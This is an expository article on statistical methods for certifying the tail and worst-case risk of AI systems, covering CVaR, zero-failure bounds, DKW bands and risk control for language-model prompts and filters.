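# Certifying the tail and worst-case behavior of AI systems

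## Averages, quantiles, tail averages and worst cases

Certifying the tail of an AI system means putting a justified limit on how bad its rare failures are, or on how often they happen. The measures used come from statistics and finance, where people have long had to reason about losses larger than any they have seen. For AI, the difficulty is scale. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a typical safety test uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in the test can therefore happen every day after deployment, and the average test score carries almost no information about it.

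### The measures

A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is, with larger numbers being worse. It can be a sum of money, or 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Outcomes vary from one use to the next, so the loss L has a probability distribution. The tail is the part of that distribution with the rare, worst outcomes.

The mean is the average loss over all uses. The exceedance probability is the probability that the loss passes a threshold fixed in advance. For the quantile, one instead fixes a probability level β, say 99%, and finds the smallest threshold that the loss does not exceed with probability at least β. In finance this is called value at risk, or VaR. Its weakness is that it does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) criticized VaR for this in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, and added that it may fail to reward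 diversification. They preferred conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 1−β share of cases. The worst case is the largest loss over every input in a stated set, however improbable the input, so defining it requires only the set and no probabilities.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave the formula for CVaR that most later work uses:

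CVaR = the minimum, over all numbers t, of t + E[(L − t)⁺] / (1 − β)

Here (L − t)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold t, or zero if it does not, and E is the average over all uses. For each t, the formula divides the average excess by the share of cases in the tail and then adds t. The CVaR is the smallest total over all choices of t.

Raising t slightly increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by that amount times P(L > t)/(1−β). The total therefore falls while more than a 1−β share of outcomes lies above t, and rises once less than that share does. This puts the minimum at the quantile, where the second term is the average excess over t within the tail, and adding t gives the average loss there. In practice, nobody has to find the quantile before computing the tail average. The expression is convex in t, so a numerical search cannot get stuck in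 a local minimum that is not the global one. With a finite sample, the sample average replaces E.

Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a loss distribution without jumps. AI losses often break that assumption, since the distribution of a score that is always 0 or 1 consists entirely of jumps. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extended the theory to discrete losses, and Acerbi and Tasche's definition also covers them. If a block of equal outcomes straddles the edge of the worst 1%, their definition counts only enough of the block to fill the 1%. An equivalent form averages all the quantiles from level β up to 1. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) uses this form to certify algorithms written by language models.

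### Two systems with the same mean

Suppose system A loses 1 in 10% of uses and nothing otherwise, while system B loses 100 in 0.1% of uses and nothing otherwise.

| Measure | System A | System B | Worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 | equal |
| Probability of any loss | 10% | 0.1% | A |
| Probability of a loss above 10 | 0 | 0.1% | B |
| Quantile at 99% | 1 | 0 | A |
| CVaR at 99% | 1 | 10 | B |
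| Worst case | 1 | 100 | B |

A's 99% quantile is 1 because only 90% of its uses are free of loss. B's is 0 because 99.9% of its uses are free of loss. The worst 1% of A's uses all lose 1. The worst 1% of B's uses lose 10 on average, because 0.1% of all uses lose 100 and the other 0.9% lose nothing. The formula also gives 10 for B, since the minimum is at t = 0, where the total is 0 + 0.1/0.01 = 10. Averaging every loss at or above B's quantile wrongly gives 0.1, because every outcome is at or above zero, and averaging only the losses strictly above it wrongly gives 100.

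So the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. A buyer would pick B by comparing 99% quantiles but A by comparing 99% CVaRs. The level matters too. Both CVaRs are 1 at the 90% level, and B's quantile jumps from 0 at 99% to 100 at 99.95%. Someone who can repair small losses as they come but could not survive a loss of 100 has good reason to avoid B, even though B has the lower 99% quantile.

It is less clear how often real models change order in this way. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three language models, two of which were also being evaluated, to score the answers of eleven models to 901 socially sensitive prompts. It then compared the eleven by mean loss and by CVaR at 95%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher mean loss than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower CVaR (3.50 against 3.78). This reversal is small and rests on about 45 prompts per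 model, and some models close together in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable. The other nine models were in the same order on both measures. The mean was therefore a fair guide to the worst 5% of losses in this test, but this does not show that it would be a fair guide to the worst one in a million.

### Scale

If every use fails independently with probability p, the chance that n uses all go well is (1−p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

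1 − (1−p)^n

If each use fails with probability p, the expected number of failures in n uses is n times p. A failure that occurs once in a million uses is expected once over a million uses, but the chance of seeing it at least once is about 63%, because some runs of a million contain no failures and others contain two or three. The chance rises to 95% over three million uses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example and treats the expected count and the chance of at least one failure as equal, which is a good approximation only when n times p is well below 1. Over a billion uses, one expects a thousand failures, but a test of a thousand uses has only a 0.1% chance of catching at least one.

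Real queries differ in risk. If query i has probability p_i of producing the failure, Jones and colleagues compute the overall risk as one minus the product of the terms (1 − p_i). A few high-risk queries can account for nearly all of this risk. Among a thousand queries, one with a 50% probability of failure outweighs the other 999 combined if each of those has a probability of one in a million.

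### Which query arrives, and what the model answers

A language model's failure rate depends on two kinds of chance, which query a user sends and which answer the model gives. The answer varies because the model draws each token (roughly, a word) at random from a distribution it has computed, so the same query can get a refusal one time and instructions the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance of a test score into the sum of two parts, the variance of the average score from question to question and the average variance among repeated answers to the same question.

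System B's losses can arise in two ways. In the first version, every query has a 0.1% chance of producing the loss of 100. In the second, one query in a thousand produces that loss every time and the rest never do. The mean, the quantile and the CVaR over all uses are the same in both versions. Suppose a tester sends 100 different queries, 1,000 times each. In the first version, she can expect about 100 failures. In the second, there is a 90% chance that her 100 queries include none of the bad ones, in which case all 100,000 answers will be free of failures. If she instead sent 100,000 different queries once each, she would find roughly 100 failures in either version and could not tell which one she was testing.

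Both patterns occur in practice. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical methods from the US standards agency, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question and varied more between questions. When judging whether arguments are valid, they varied more between repeated answers to the same question than between questions. For safety, the variation between repeated answers can be very large. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When each model gave only its most probable answer, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

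Anyone reporting a tail measure therefore has to state which distribution the tail is taken from. For example, if we first average the loss over answers and then take the CVaR at 99% over queries, the version of B with uniform risk scores 0.1 and the version with a few bad queries scores 10. The same choice matters for worst cases. A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible text some positive probability, so the worst case over answers is the worst text anyone could write. Useful worst-case claims about such a model concern the probability of a harmful answer to the worst query.

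### Certificates, estimates and forecasts

Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to 520 test prompts. The natural estimate of its failure rate is zero, but an estimate is a best guess and may be wrong in either direction by an unstated amount. A certificate is a bound that holds under stated assumptions, either for certain or with a stated confidence. If the prompts were independent draws from the distribution in question, this test certifies with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.57%. A forecast is a guess about conditions that nobody has yet observed, such as a hundred times as many queries.

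*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such certificates and describes how to produce a statistical one. The tester writes a precise specification, for instance that a response is safe with probability at least 0.99 over a stated distribution of prompts. The tester then draws independent prompts from that distribution, counts the good outcomes, and uses the count to calculate an interval at a chosen confidence level. A certificate can also put a lower bound on the chance of failure. The researchers certified with 95% confidence that Qwen3 4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts.

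Some certificates involve no confidence level. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, fix one prompt, search for harmful answers to it, and add up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to the answers they find. The sum is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, however many harmful answers the search misses. *BEAVER* (2025) similarly computes both lower and upper bounds, which are valid whenever the computation stops. A bound for one prompt accounts only for the randomness of the model's answers, not for which prompts the model receives.

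Nazeri and colleagues object that the method of Jones and colleagues yields empirical estimates without guarantees. That is correct, and Jones and colleagues call their results forecasts. They used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A certificate could not have extrapolated that far from 900 queries, but nothing indicated in advance which forecasts would be in the other 14%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams and colleagues, 2026) also forecasts how often a model will misbehave in real use.

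A confidence level describes how reliably a procedure produces true bounds. If many testers each compute a 95% bound from their own fresh samples, at least 95% of those bounds will be true in the long run. The probability that one particular bound is true is a different quantity, which depends on what one believed about the model beforehand.

For safety the bound is usually one-sided, because only errors in one direction do harm. PNNL's *One-Sided Confidence Interval*, a page of statistical guidance from a US national laboratory, has an example from soil testing in which 25 samples average 11.9 parts per million of lead and the upper 90% bound is 12.4, with no lower limit. Putting the whole allowance for error on one side makes the bound tighter. For the 520 clean prompts, a failure rate p would produce a clean run with probability (1−p)^520, which drops to 5% when p reaches 0.57%. A clean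 run would be less likely at any higher rate, so 0.57% is the one-sided 95% bound. A two-sided interval at the same confidence would end at 0.71%.

These calculations assume independent samples. If the 520 prompts were 52 requests in ten wordings each, and the ten wordings always succeeded or failed together, the tester would have only 52 independent observations and the bound would rise to 5.6%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists two further conditions for applying a test result to deployment: the test inputs must represent the inputs in deployment, and the model's good behavior must extend beyond the prompts tested. A larger sample does not ensure that either condition holds.

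### Six views and three questions

People disagree about how to draw conclusions about the tail from a limited test. Some accept only bounds that hold whatever the shape of the tail, even though these bounds require more samples. Others extrapolate beyond the data with extreme-value theory, the mathematics of how the largest values in a sample behave. A third group deliberately samples failures more often, then corrects the estimate for this. Others would replace sampling with proof, or with a search for the worst input. Advocates of risk-averse training want to build systems with smaller tails. The most pessimistic think the rates that matter for catastrophe are too low for any feasible test to measure.

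They differ on three questions. The first is whether the tail continues smoothly beyond the data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives reason for caution, because it found three ways a textbook analysis of a tail's shape would have produced a false but publishable result. The second question is whether test inputs match those met in use, and whether failures are independent. The third is whether an estimate of the tail stays true once people act on it.

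## The case for bounds that assume nothing about the tail

Some researchers accept a number as a certificate only if it follows from the samples without assuming anything about the tail's shape. Suppose a system shows no loss in 10,000 uses. It may be harmless, or it may cause a huge loss once in ten million uses, and the 10,000 results will almost certainly look the same in both cases. An analyst who extends a fitted curve to one in ten million is relying on the curve's assumed shape to tell the two cases apart. A distribution-free bound, which holds whatever the shape of the loss distribution, has to allow for both.

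These bounds still require independent samples from the distribution of interest and a sample size fixed beforehand, and a bound on a tail average also requires a known upper limit on the loss. Supporters prefer these conditions because a careful tester can arrange the first two and can sometimes prove the third, whereas nobody can check a tail's shape beyond the data. However, the tester must either collect many samples or accept a loose bound.

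### A run with no failures

The 0.57% bound for 520 clean prompts came from setting the chance of a clean run equal to 5%. For n clean trials, the same step gives a 95% upper bound of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Statisticians call it the rule of three. Medical writers first discussed it in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* reminds surgeons who claim zero mortality in their series of operations that a complication absent from a series can still happen. After 300 operations without a death, the upper bound on the death rate is still 1%.

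The number of trials required is inversely proportional to the failure rate being certified. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the bound to a detector of AI-written text, and calculates that certifying a false-alarm rate below one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes 2,995 human documents with no false alarms. For a rate of one in a million, the same formula gives 2,995,731 trials without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99% has a smaller effect, increasing that requirement only to about 4.6 million.

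### When some trials fail

The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, extends this reasoning to any number of failures. After k failures in n trials, the upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. For a two-sided 95% interval, each chance is 2.5% instead. The one-sided upper limit is the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k+1 and n−k. For rare failures, it is about 4.74/n after one failure, 6.30/n after two and 17.0/n after ten. A single failure therefore raises the number of trials needed to certify a failure rate of at most one in a million from 3.0 million to 4.74 million.

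Planning for 3.0 million trials and extending to 4.74 million if one fails breaks the guarantee. A system whose failure rate is exactly one in a million has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage and a 2.6% chance of passing at the second, so the true error rate is 7.6%. A tester who keeps restarting until a run has no failures will eventually pass any system. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* requires the tester to fix the audit's size before seeing any outcome, and notes that stopping rules that depend on the results need a different, sequential procedure.

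The choice of formula matters a great deal when failures are rare. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which decides when a language model should decline to answer, presents both Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding's bound adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the failure rate observed in n trials, where δ is the allowed chance of error. After 10,000 trials without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 1.22% at 95% confidence, while Clopper–Pearson gives 0.03%. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million with Hoeffding's bound would take about 1.5 trillion trials without a failure. Both bounds are valid for every failure rate, but Hoeffding's is looser for rare failures because it makes the same allowance for chance at all rates, and counts of rare events vary much less than counts of common ones.

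Nazeri and colleagues point out that the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is usually zero for rare harms, because a sample with no harmful answers is compatible with a rate of zero. In one of their tests, sampling found no harmful answers and the lower limit was zero. Until failures appear, random samples therefore give little help to someone who wants to prove that a model is dangerous.

### The Bayesian objection

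Bayesian statisticians object to treating the upper limit as the failure rate. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it with the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that upper 95% bounds, chosen to be conservative, may backfire in later decisions. Suppose an old system is known to fail in 0.2% of uses and a new one has completed 1,000 trials without a failure. The new system's bound is 0.3%, so a buyer who compares the two figures keeps the old one. Yet a system with a 0.2% failure rate would complete 1,000 trials without a failure only 13.5% of the time, so the clean run is some evidence that the new system is better.

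Drug regulation has a similar difficulty. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance prescribes the rule of three for estimating the frequency of a side effect that was absent from the trials and that doctors reported only after the drug went on sale. The estimate can be far too high. With 3,000 trial patients, the rule gives one in a thousand for a reaction that may affect one patient in a million.

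The objection is sound for decisions, but a prior is itself an assumption about rates nobody has observed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* acknowledges that priors meant to carry no information can give conflicting results. After n clean trials, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/n, while Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, gives 1.9/n. The paper recommends openly using real background knowledge. For a new AI system with no track record, there may be little such knowledge, and a developer and a regulator may disagree about what it is. The advantage of the distribution-free bound is that both must accept it if they accept how the test was run.

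### Bounding a quantile

The same counting argument works for losses of any size. The largest of n sampled losses can fall below the true 99% quantile only if every sample does, which has a probability of at most 0.99^n. At n = 299 this drops below 5%, so the largest of 299 losses is an upper bound on the 99% quantile with 95% confidence. This holds for any loss distribution, including one with no upper limit.

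With more data, the tester can get a tighter bound by using a smaller observed loss. In a sample of 10,000, about 100 losses should lie at or above the 99% quantile. The chance that 83 or fewer do is just under 5%, so the 84th largest loss is an upper bound on the quantile with at least 95% confidence. Statisticians call such ranked observations order statistics. The argument depends only on how many losses fall on each side of the quantile, not on how far away they are. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) also gives guarantees for estimated quantiles without restricting the tail, but its guarantees for CVaR require tail assumptions.

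### Bounding a tail average

CVaR is harder to bound because it depends on how large the worst losses are, including those too rare to appear in the sample. The usual solution is to put a confidence band around the loss distribution, then find the worst distribution that fits inside it.

The band comes from an inequality that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (DKW) proved in 1956 and Massart sharpened in 1990. For every loss x, let F(x) be the true share of uses with a loss of at most x, and let F̂(x) be the same share in the sample. For δ up to one half, the inequality guarantees with probability at least 1−δ that

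F(x) ≥ F̂(x) − ε for every x at once, where ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The true distribution can therefore have somewhat more probability on large losses than the sample has, but only by ε. To build the worst case, one takes a share ε of the probability away from the smallest losses and puts it on the largest possible loss, M. Every quantile of the resulting distribution is at least as large as that of any other distribution in the band, so its CVaR is the largest too. This gives

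CVaR ≤ [ε × M + (1−β−ε) × (average of the worst 1−β−ε share of the sample)] / (1−β)

If ε is as large as 1−β, the added losses fill the whole tail and the bound is M. This bound is vacuous because M is already a known upper limit on the loss.

If 10,000 samples all have zero loss, ε is 0.0122 at 95% confidence. That is more than the 0.01 in the worst 1%, so the DKW bound on the CVaR of that tail is vacuous. The rule of three gives a much tighter bound from the same data. It implies, at the same confidence, that at most 0.03% of uses have any loss. Even if each of those loses the full M, they make up only 3% of the worst 1%, so the CVaR is at most 3% of M.

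| Samples, all with zero loss | ε | DKW bound on the worst 1% | Zero-failure bound on the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0387 | 100% of M | 29.9% of M |
| 10,000 | 0.0122 | 100% of M | 3.0% of M |
| 100,000 | 0.0039 | 38.7% of M | 0.30% of M |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 12.2% of M | 0.030% of M |

The DKW band is loose here because it has the same width everywhere. With 10,000 samples, the observed share has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points at the median but only 0.017 points where the true share is 99.97%, so a band wide enough for the middle is much too wide for the tail. For the same reason, the DKW band gives no bound on the 99% quantile until there are about 15,000 samples, whereas counting directly requires only 299.

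The zero-failure method treats every positive loss as a loss of M, so the DKW bound may be tighter when most positive losses are small. A tester who wants to report the lower of the two bounds has to split the allowance for error between them. With each at 97.5% confidence, the 3.0% in the example becomes 3.7%.

### Bounds that depend on the size of the tail

Other results bound the error of the estimated CVaR directly, without a band around the whole distribution. In *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* (2007), Brown proved that for bounded losses the probability of a given error falls exponentially as the sample grows. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) credits Brown with the first such bounds. But for errors in one direction, Brown's bound weakened faster than necessary as the tail share shrank, and Wang and Gao corrected this in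 2010.

In 2019, Thomas and Learned-Miller used the DKW band to derive an upper bound that requires no lower limit on the loss and also holds for losses that jump from one value to another. In Thomas (2020), *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, the comparison with Brown's upper bound depends on the tail share, 1−β. The allowance for error grows as 1/√(1−β) in Brown's bound and as 1/(1−β) in the DKW bound. Moving from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% at the same accuracy therefore takes ten times as many samples with Brown's method and a hundred times as many with the DKW band.

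A bound with a better growth rate can still be looser in practice. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) gives a bound of Brown's type with explicit constants. For a sample of 10,000 zero losses, its formula gives a bound of 64% of M on the worst 1%, where the DKW bound is vacuous. For the worst 5%, it gives 28%, and the DKW bound is tighter at 24%. Both are much looser than the zero-failure bound for this sample. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* reports that Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound performs very well in practice despite its worse dependence on the tail share.

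Brown's proof needs a continuous loss, so it does not cover a score that is always 0 or 1. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) reports that Wang and Gao's proof also appears to need continuity, though they did not say so, and gives a simpler proof for any bounded loss. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) derives Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound as a special case of a more general theorem. It also rewrites the bound, originally a weighted sum of ranked losses, as the CVaR of an altered distribution, which is easier to interpret.

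### Losses with no known limit

All these CVaR bounds contain M, and this is unavoidable. Suppose a method gives an upper bound of 5 on the mean loss after observing 10,000 zero losses. If a system loses 10 million with probability one in a million, its mean loss is 10, but 99% of samples of 10,000 uses contain no loss, so the method is wrong 99% of the time. A bound larger than 5 would fail in the same way for a system with a larger rare loss. No method can therefore give a finite upper bound on the mean that is reliable for every system. The same is true of CVaR, because CVaR is never smaller than the mean and any upper bound on it is also an upper bound on the mean.

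Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the general result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. It covers methods that randomize or that decide during sampling whether to collect more data, as Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. Knowing that the mean is finite, or even that the loss has some upper limit, is not enough unless the tester knows the limit. The sample average converges to the true mean for every system with a finite mean, but the number of samples this takes depends on the system, and the tester does not know which system she has.

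Quantiles can be bounded without assumptions about the tail because moving a tiny amount of probability to an enormous loss barely shifts them. Chen's notes list the largest possible loss, along with the variance, among the quantities that no sample can bound from above. If a loss of M happens once in a trillion uses, a test of any realistic size will almost certainly miss it. From 10,000 samples one can certify with 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of uses exceed the largest loss observed, but not how far they exceed it. Any limit on the maximum has to come from knowledge of the system, such as a known cap on what an account can spend.

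Even specialists can overlook this dependence. The published version of Thomas and Learned-Miller's paper stated that their upper bound did not depend on the loss's upper limit. Thomas corrected this in the errata, explaining that the bound depends on the upper limit but not the lower one.

A known limit on some average can replace M. Suppose the tester knows that the mean squared loss is at most 1. Then the average loss in the worst 1% of cases cannot exceed 10, because a larger average there would be enough to push the mean squared loss above 1. This bound holds before any testing, and 10,000 clean trials lower it to about 1.7. In this case, most of the protection against a huge unseen loss comes from the assumed limit, which someone has to justify.

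Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, studied losses that have no upper limit but meet conditions of this kind. They call a tail light if the probability of exceeding t falls at least exponentially as t grows. For light tails, the usual sample estimate of CVaR has an exponentially small chance of being off by a given amount. For heavy tails, they assume that the average of the loss raised to some power p, with p above 1 and at most 2, is below a known number u. Their estimator discards the i-th sample if it exceeds (u·i/ln(1/δ))^(1/p), a cutoff that rises with i. With p = 2, u = 1 and δ = 0.05, the cutoff at the 10,000th sample is about 58.

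Discarding the largest losses stops one extreme value from dominating the estimate of the tail average, and u limits how much the discarded part can matter. The heavier the tail, the more samples the method needs. Halving the error takes four times as many samples when p = 2, eight times as many when p = 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many when p = 1.1.

These results have another drawback for certification, which is that their formulas contain constants that depend on the unknown distribution, such as how densely losses cluster around the quantile. They show how fast the error shrinks, but a tester cannot compute a bound from her sample alone. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) also handles heavy tails by truncation and also needs a known limit on a moment of the loss. Such results do not strictly belong to the assumption-free view, because the tester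 has to assume something about the tail before she starts.

### Certifying programs that language models write

*Robustness Starts with the Objective* is a current example of the DKW bound in use. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues had a language model write heuristics, which are quick approximate programs for problems such as packing virtual machines onto servers. They wanted to replace an existing heuristic without making any group of cases much worse. They ran both programs on each test case and defined the loss as the new program's cost minus the old one's. They then bounded the CVaR of this loss for the worst 5% of cases.

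If that CVaR is negative, the new program is cheaper on average even over the 5% of cases where it compares worst, so it is also cheaper on average overall. It also comes closer to the best possible solution in the tail, and showing this doesn't require computing that solution. The new program's distance from the optimum is the old program's distance plus the difference between the two programs, and the CVaR of a sum is never more than the sum of the CVaRs. A negative CVaR for the difference therefore guarantees a smaller CVaR for the distance, a guarantee that quantiles don't provide.

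Reducing ε to 0.01 at 99% confidence takes 23,026 independent cases, and the researchers used about 28,000 per problem. At that size ε is 0.009, and about 18% of the bound's weight falls on M, the most the new program could underperform the old one, so even a good program fails if M is large. The researchers worked out M by hand from each program's code and the limits on its inputs. M is zero when a program computes both solutions and keeps the better one.

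| Problem | Runs certified | Upper bound on CVaR, as % of the old program's mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting requests to a GPU batch | 5 of 5 | −4.23 to −2.80 |
| Packing virtual machines (Azure) | 5 of 5 | −5.17 to −4.85 |
| Packing items known in advance | 5 of 5 | −0.29 to −0.18 |
| Routing network traffic | 4 of 5 | −0.32 to 0.00 |
| Placing servers | 3 of 5 | −0.22 to +371.68 |
| Matching as offers arrive | 2 of 5 | −0.42 to +5.54 |
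| Packing items as they arrive | 0 of 5 | 0.00 to +93.07 |

Of the 35 runs, 24 earned a certificate. Five of these certificates are exact because the researchers evaluated every case in a finite set for the Azure packing problem. The other 19 are statistical. The 99% confidence applies to each program separately, so the expected number of false certificates over the 30 programs they tested by sampling is at most 0.3.

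In the server placement example, certification depended heavily on M. All five programs did better than the old one in the worst 5% of the sampled cases. Three of them kept the old solution whenever it was cheaper, which rules out a rare disaster by construction, and these three were certified. For the other two, the best available limit on the extra cost was 134,000, and with 18% of the weight on that figure, no realistic sample result could have produced a negative bound. Both may well be good programs, but the test cannot rule out a rare disaster in them.

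The certificates can also greatly understate the improvement. On small server-placement problems, where the best solution could be computed, the old program's average distance from that solution in the worst 5% of cases was 2,173. The CVaR of the difference guaranteed reductions in this average of 6 to 28, but the actual reductions were 1,685 to 2,157. The guarantee is weak because the cases where the new program compares worst with the old one are mostly cases where the old one did not do badly.

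Before writing any programs, the researchers also check whether a certificate is possible. If the old program is already optimal in more than 5% of cases, no new program can beat it on those cases, and the CVaR for the worst 5% cannot be negative. They compute a Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the share of cases in which the old program is provably optimal. This check ruled out an eighth problem, scheduling jobs on identical machines, where that share was 35.5%. The certificates they issued hold only for the distribution of cases they sampled from, so a change in the workload requires a new test.

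## Applying assumption-free bounds to language models, and the errors of the judge

The certificates for packing and routing programs depend on measures of performance that a computer can calculate exactly. A developer who wants to certify a language model rarely has one, so she usually relies on a judge (a person, a classifier or another model) to decide which answers are harmful. But she can change the system's behavior without retraining the model, by rewriting its instructions, filtering its answers or having it refuse some requests.

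Risk control is a procedure for choosing among such settings. The developer fixes a loss, a measure of risk such as the mean or the CVaR, a target α and an allowed chance of error δ. She runs each setting on calibration data, which are independent samples of the inputs she expects, and computes an upper bound on its risk. She deploys a setting only if its bound is below α.

### Testing many settings

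Suppose 20 prompts all have a true risk slightly above the target. At 95% confidence, each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one prompt passes could be as high as 64%. If any passed, the developer would deploy a prompt whose risk is above the target.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowance for error equally among the settings. Each of the 20 prompts must then pass at 99.75% confidence, which keeps the chance of any false pass below 5% even if all the tests use the same queries. The bound loosens fairly slowly as settings are added. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.0/n for one setting, 6.0/n for 20 settings and 9.9/n for a thousand.

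Settings with a natural order may need no correction for multiple testing. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tests a filter's thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. This procedure can certify a threshold that misses the target only if it passes the first such threshold in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. The developer has to fix the order before looking at the losses.

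Learn then Test (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of selecting settings, and others have used it mainly to control mean losses. Quantile Risk Control (Snell and colleagues, 2022) bounds all the quantiles of the loss at once, so the developer can combine the bounds into a bound on the CVaR or any other weighted average of quantiles.

In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) used both methods to choose a prompt. In their chatbot experiment, they compared 20 system prompts, the standing instructions that precede each user's query, on 3,500 queries. A classifier scored the toxicity of each answer. A prompt passed if they could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of its answers would score no more than 0.05. From the prompts that passed, they chose the one with the most helpful answers on average. The most helpful of the 20 prompts had failed,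 and it exceeded the toxicity limit on new queries, while the chosen prompt stayed within it.

A prompt tested alone passes if at most about 6.7% of its 3,500 answers exceed the limit. A Bonferroni correction for 20 prompts lowers this cutoff to about 6.3%. A larger concern is that the guarantee covers only a quantile, so the remaining 7.5% of answers could be far more toxic.

### Controlling a tail average with an unreliable scorer

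Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, control the tail average itself, and they allow for a machine scorer that disagrees with people. Their measure of risk is a weighted average of quantiles:

R = ∫₀¹ q(p) w(p) dp

Here q(p) is the loss at quantile level p, and the weights w(p) are nonnegative and sum to 1. Equal weights at every level give the mean, and equal weights on only the levels from β to 1 give the CVaR.

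The procedure treats human ratings as the truth. For each calibration prompt, the model generates a set of candidate answers, people rate all of them, and the machine scores them too. A filter with threshold λ keeps the answers whose machine score is below λ. The loss for that prompt is the worst human rating among the answers kept, or zero if the filter keeps none. Raising λ can only add answers, so it never lowers the loss. The developer raises λ until the upper bound on R exceeds the target, then deploys the last threshold that passed.

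In use, the system samples answers until one scores below the threshold, and declines to answer if none does. This stage requires no human ratings. The guarantee holds whichever of the kept answers the system shows, because the calibration used the worst of them. The guarantee also requires a limit on the number of attempts, because the calibration gave a loss of zero to prompts with no acceptable candidate. The bound concerns human ratings, so it remains valid even if the machine scorer is poor, but the system must then discard many good answers to exclude the bad ones.

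Chen and colleagues describe their guarantees as valid for finite samples. This is true of two versions of their method, one using the DKW band and the other using the Berk–Jones band, which is narrower in the tail. The version they recommend adds 1.645 standard errors to the sample's weighted average for 95% confidence. Their theorem for this version holds only in the limit of large samples. It also assumes a loss distribution without jumps, although every refusal has a loss of exactly zero.

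For the experiments, Llama 2 7B wrote 40 answers to each of 10,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic replies. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, supplied the "human" ratings in place of people, and three copies of it, retrained on skewed data, served as machine scorers. Their rankings correlated with the original's at 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. The researchers calibrated on 6,000 prompts and tested on the other 4,000, aiming for an average toxicity of 0.15 to 0.35 over the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of prompts. These targets required substantial filtering, since discarding the most toxic 10% of responses still left a tail average of about 0.36. Discarding 20% left about 0.14.

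All three versions kept the tail average below the target on the test prompts. The recommended version came closest to the target and needed the fewest attempts per accepted answer, and its advantage grew as the tail shrank. Better-correlated scorers also reduced attempts. The DKW version did worse because its band is too wide for the tail. With 6,000 prompts, ε is 1.75%, so for the worst 10% the bound cannot fall below 17.5% of the highest possible rating.

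The worst 10% is a much broader tail than the one that matters for catastrophic failures. At the worst 0.1%, the estimate would depend on about six of the 6,000 calibration prompts, too few to trust a formula that holds for large samples.

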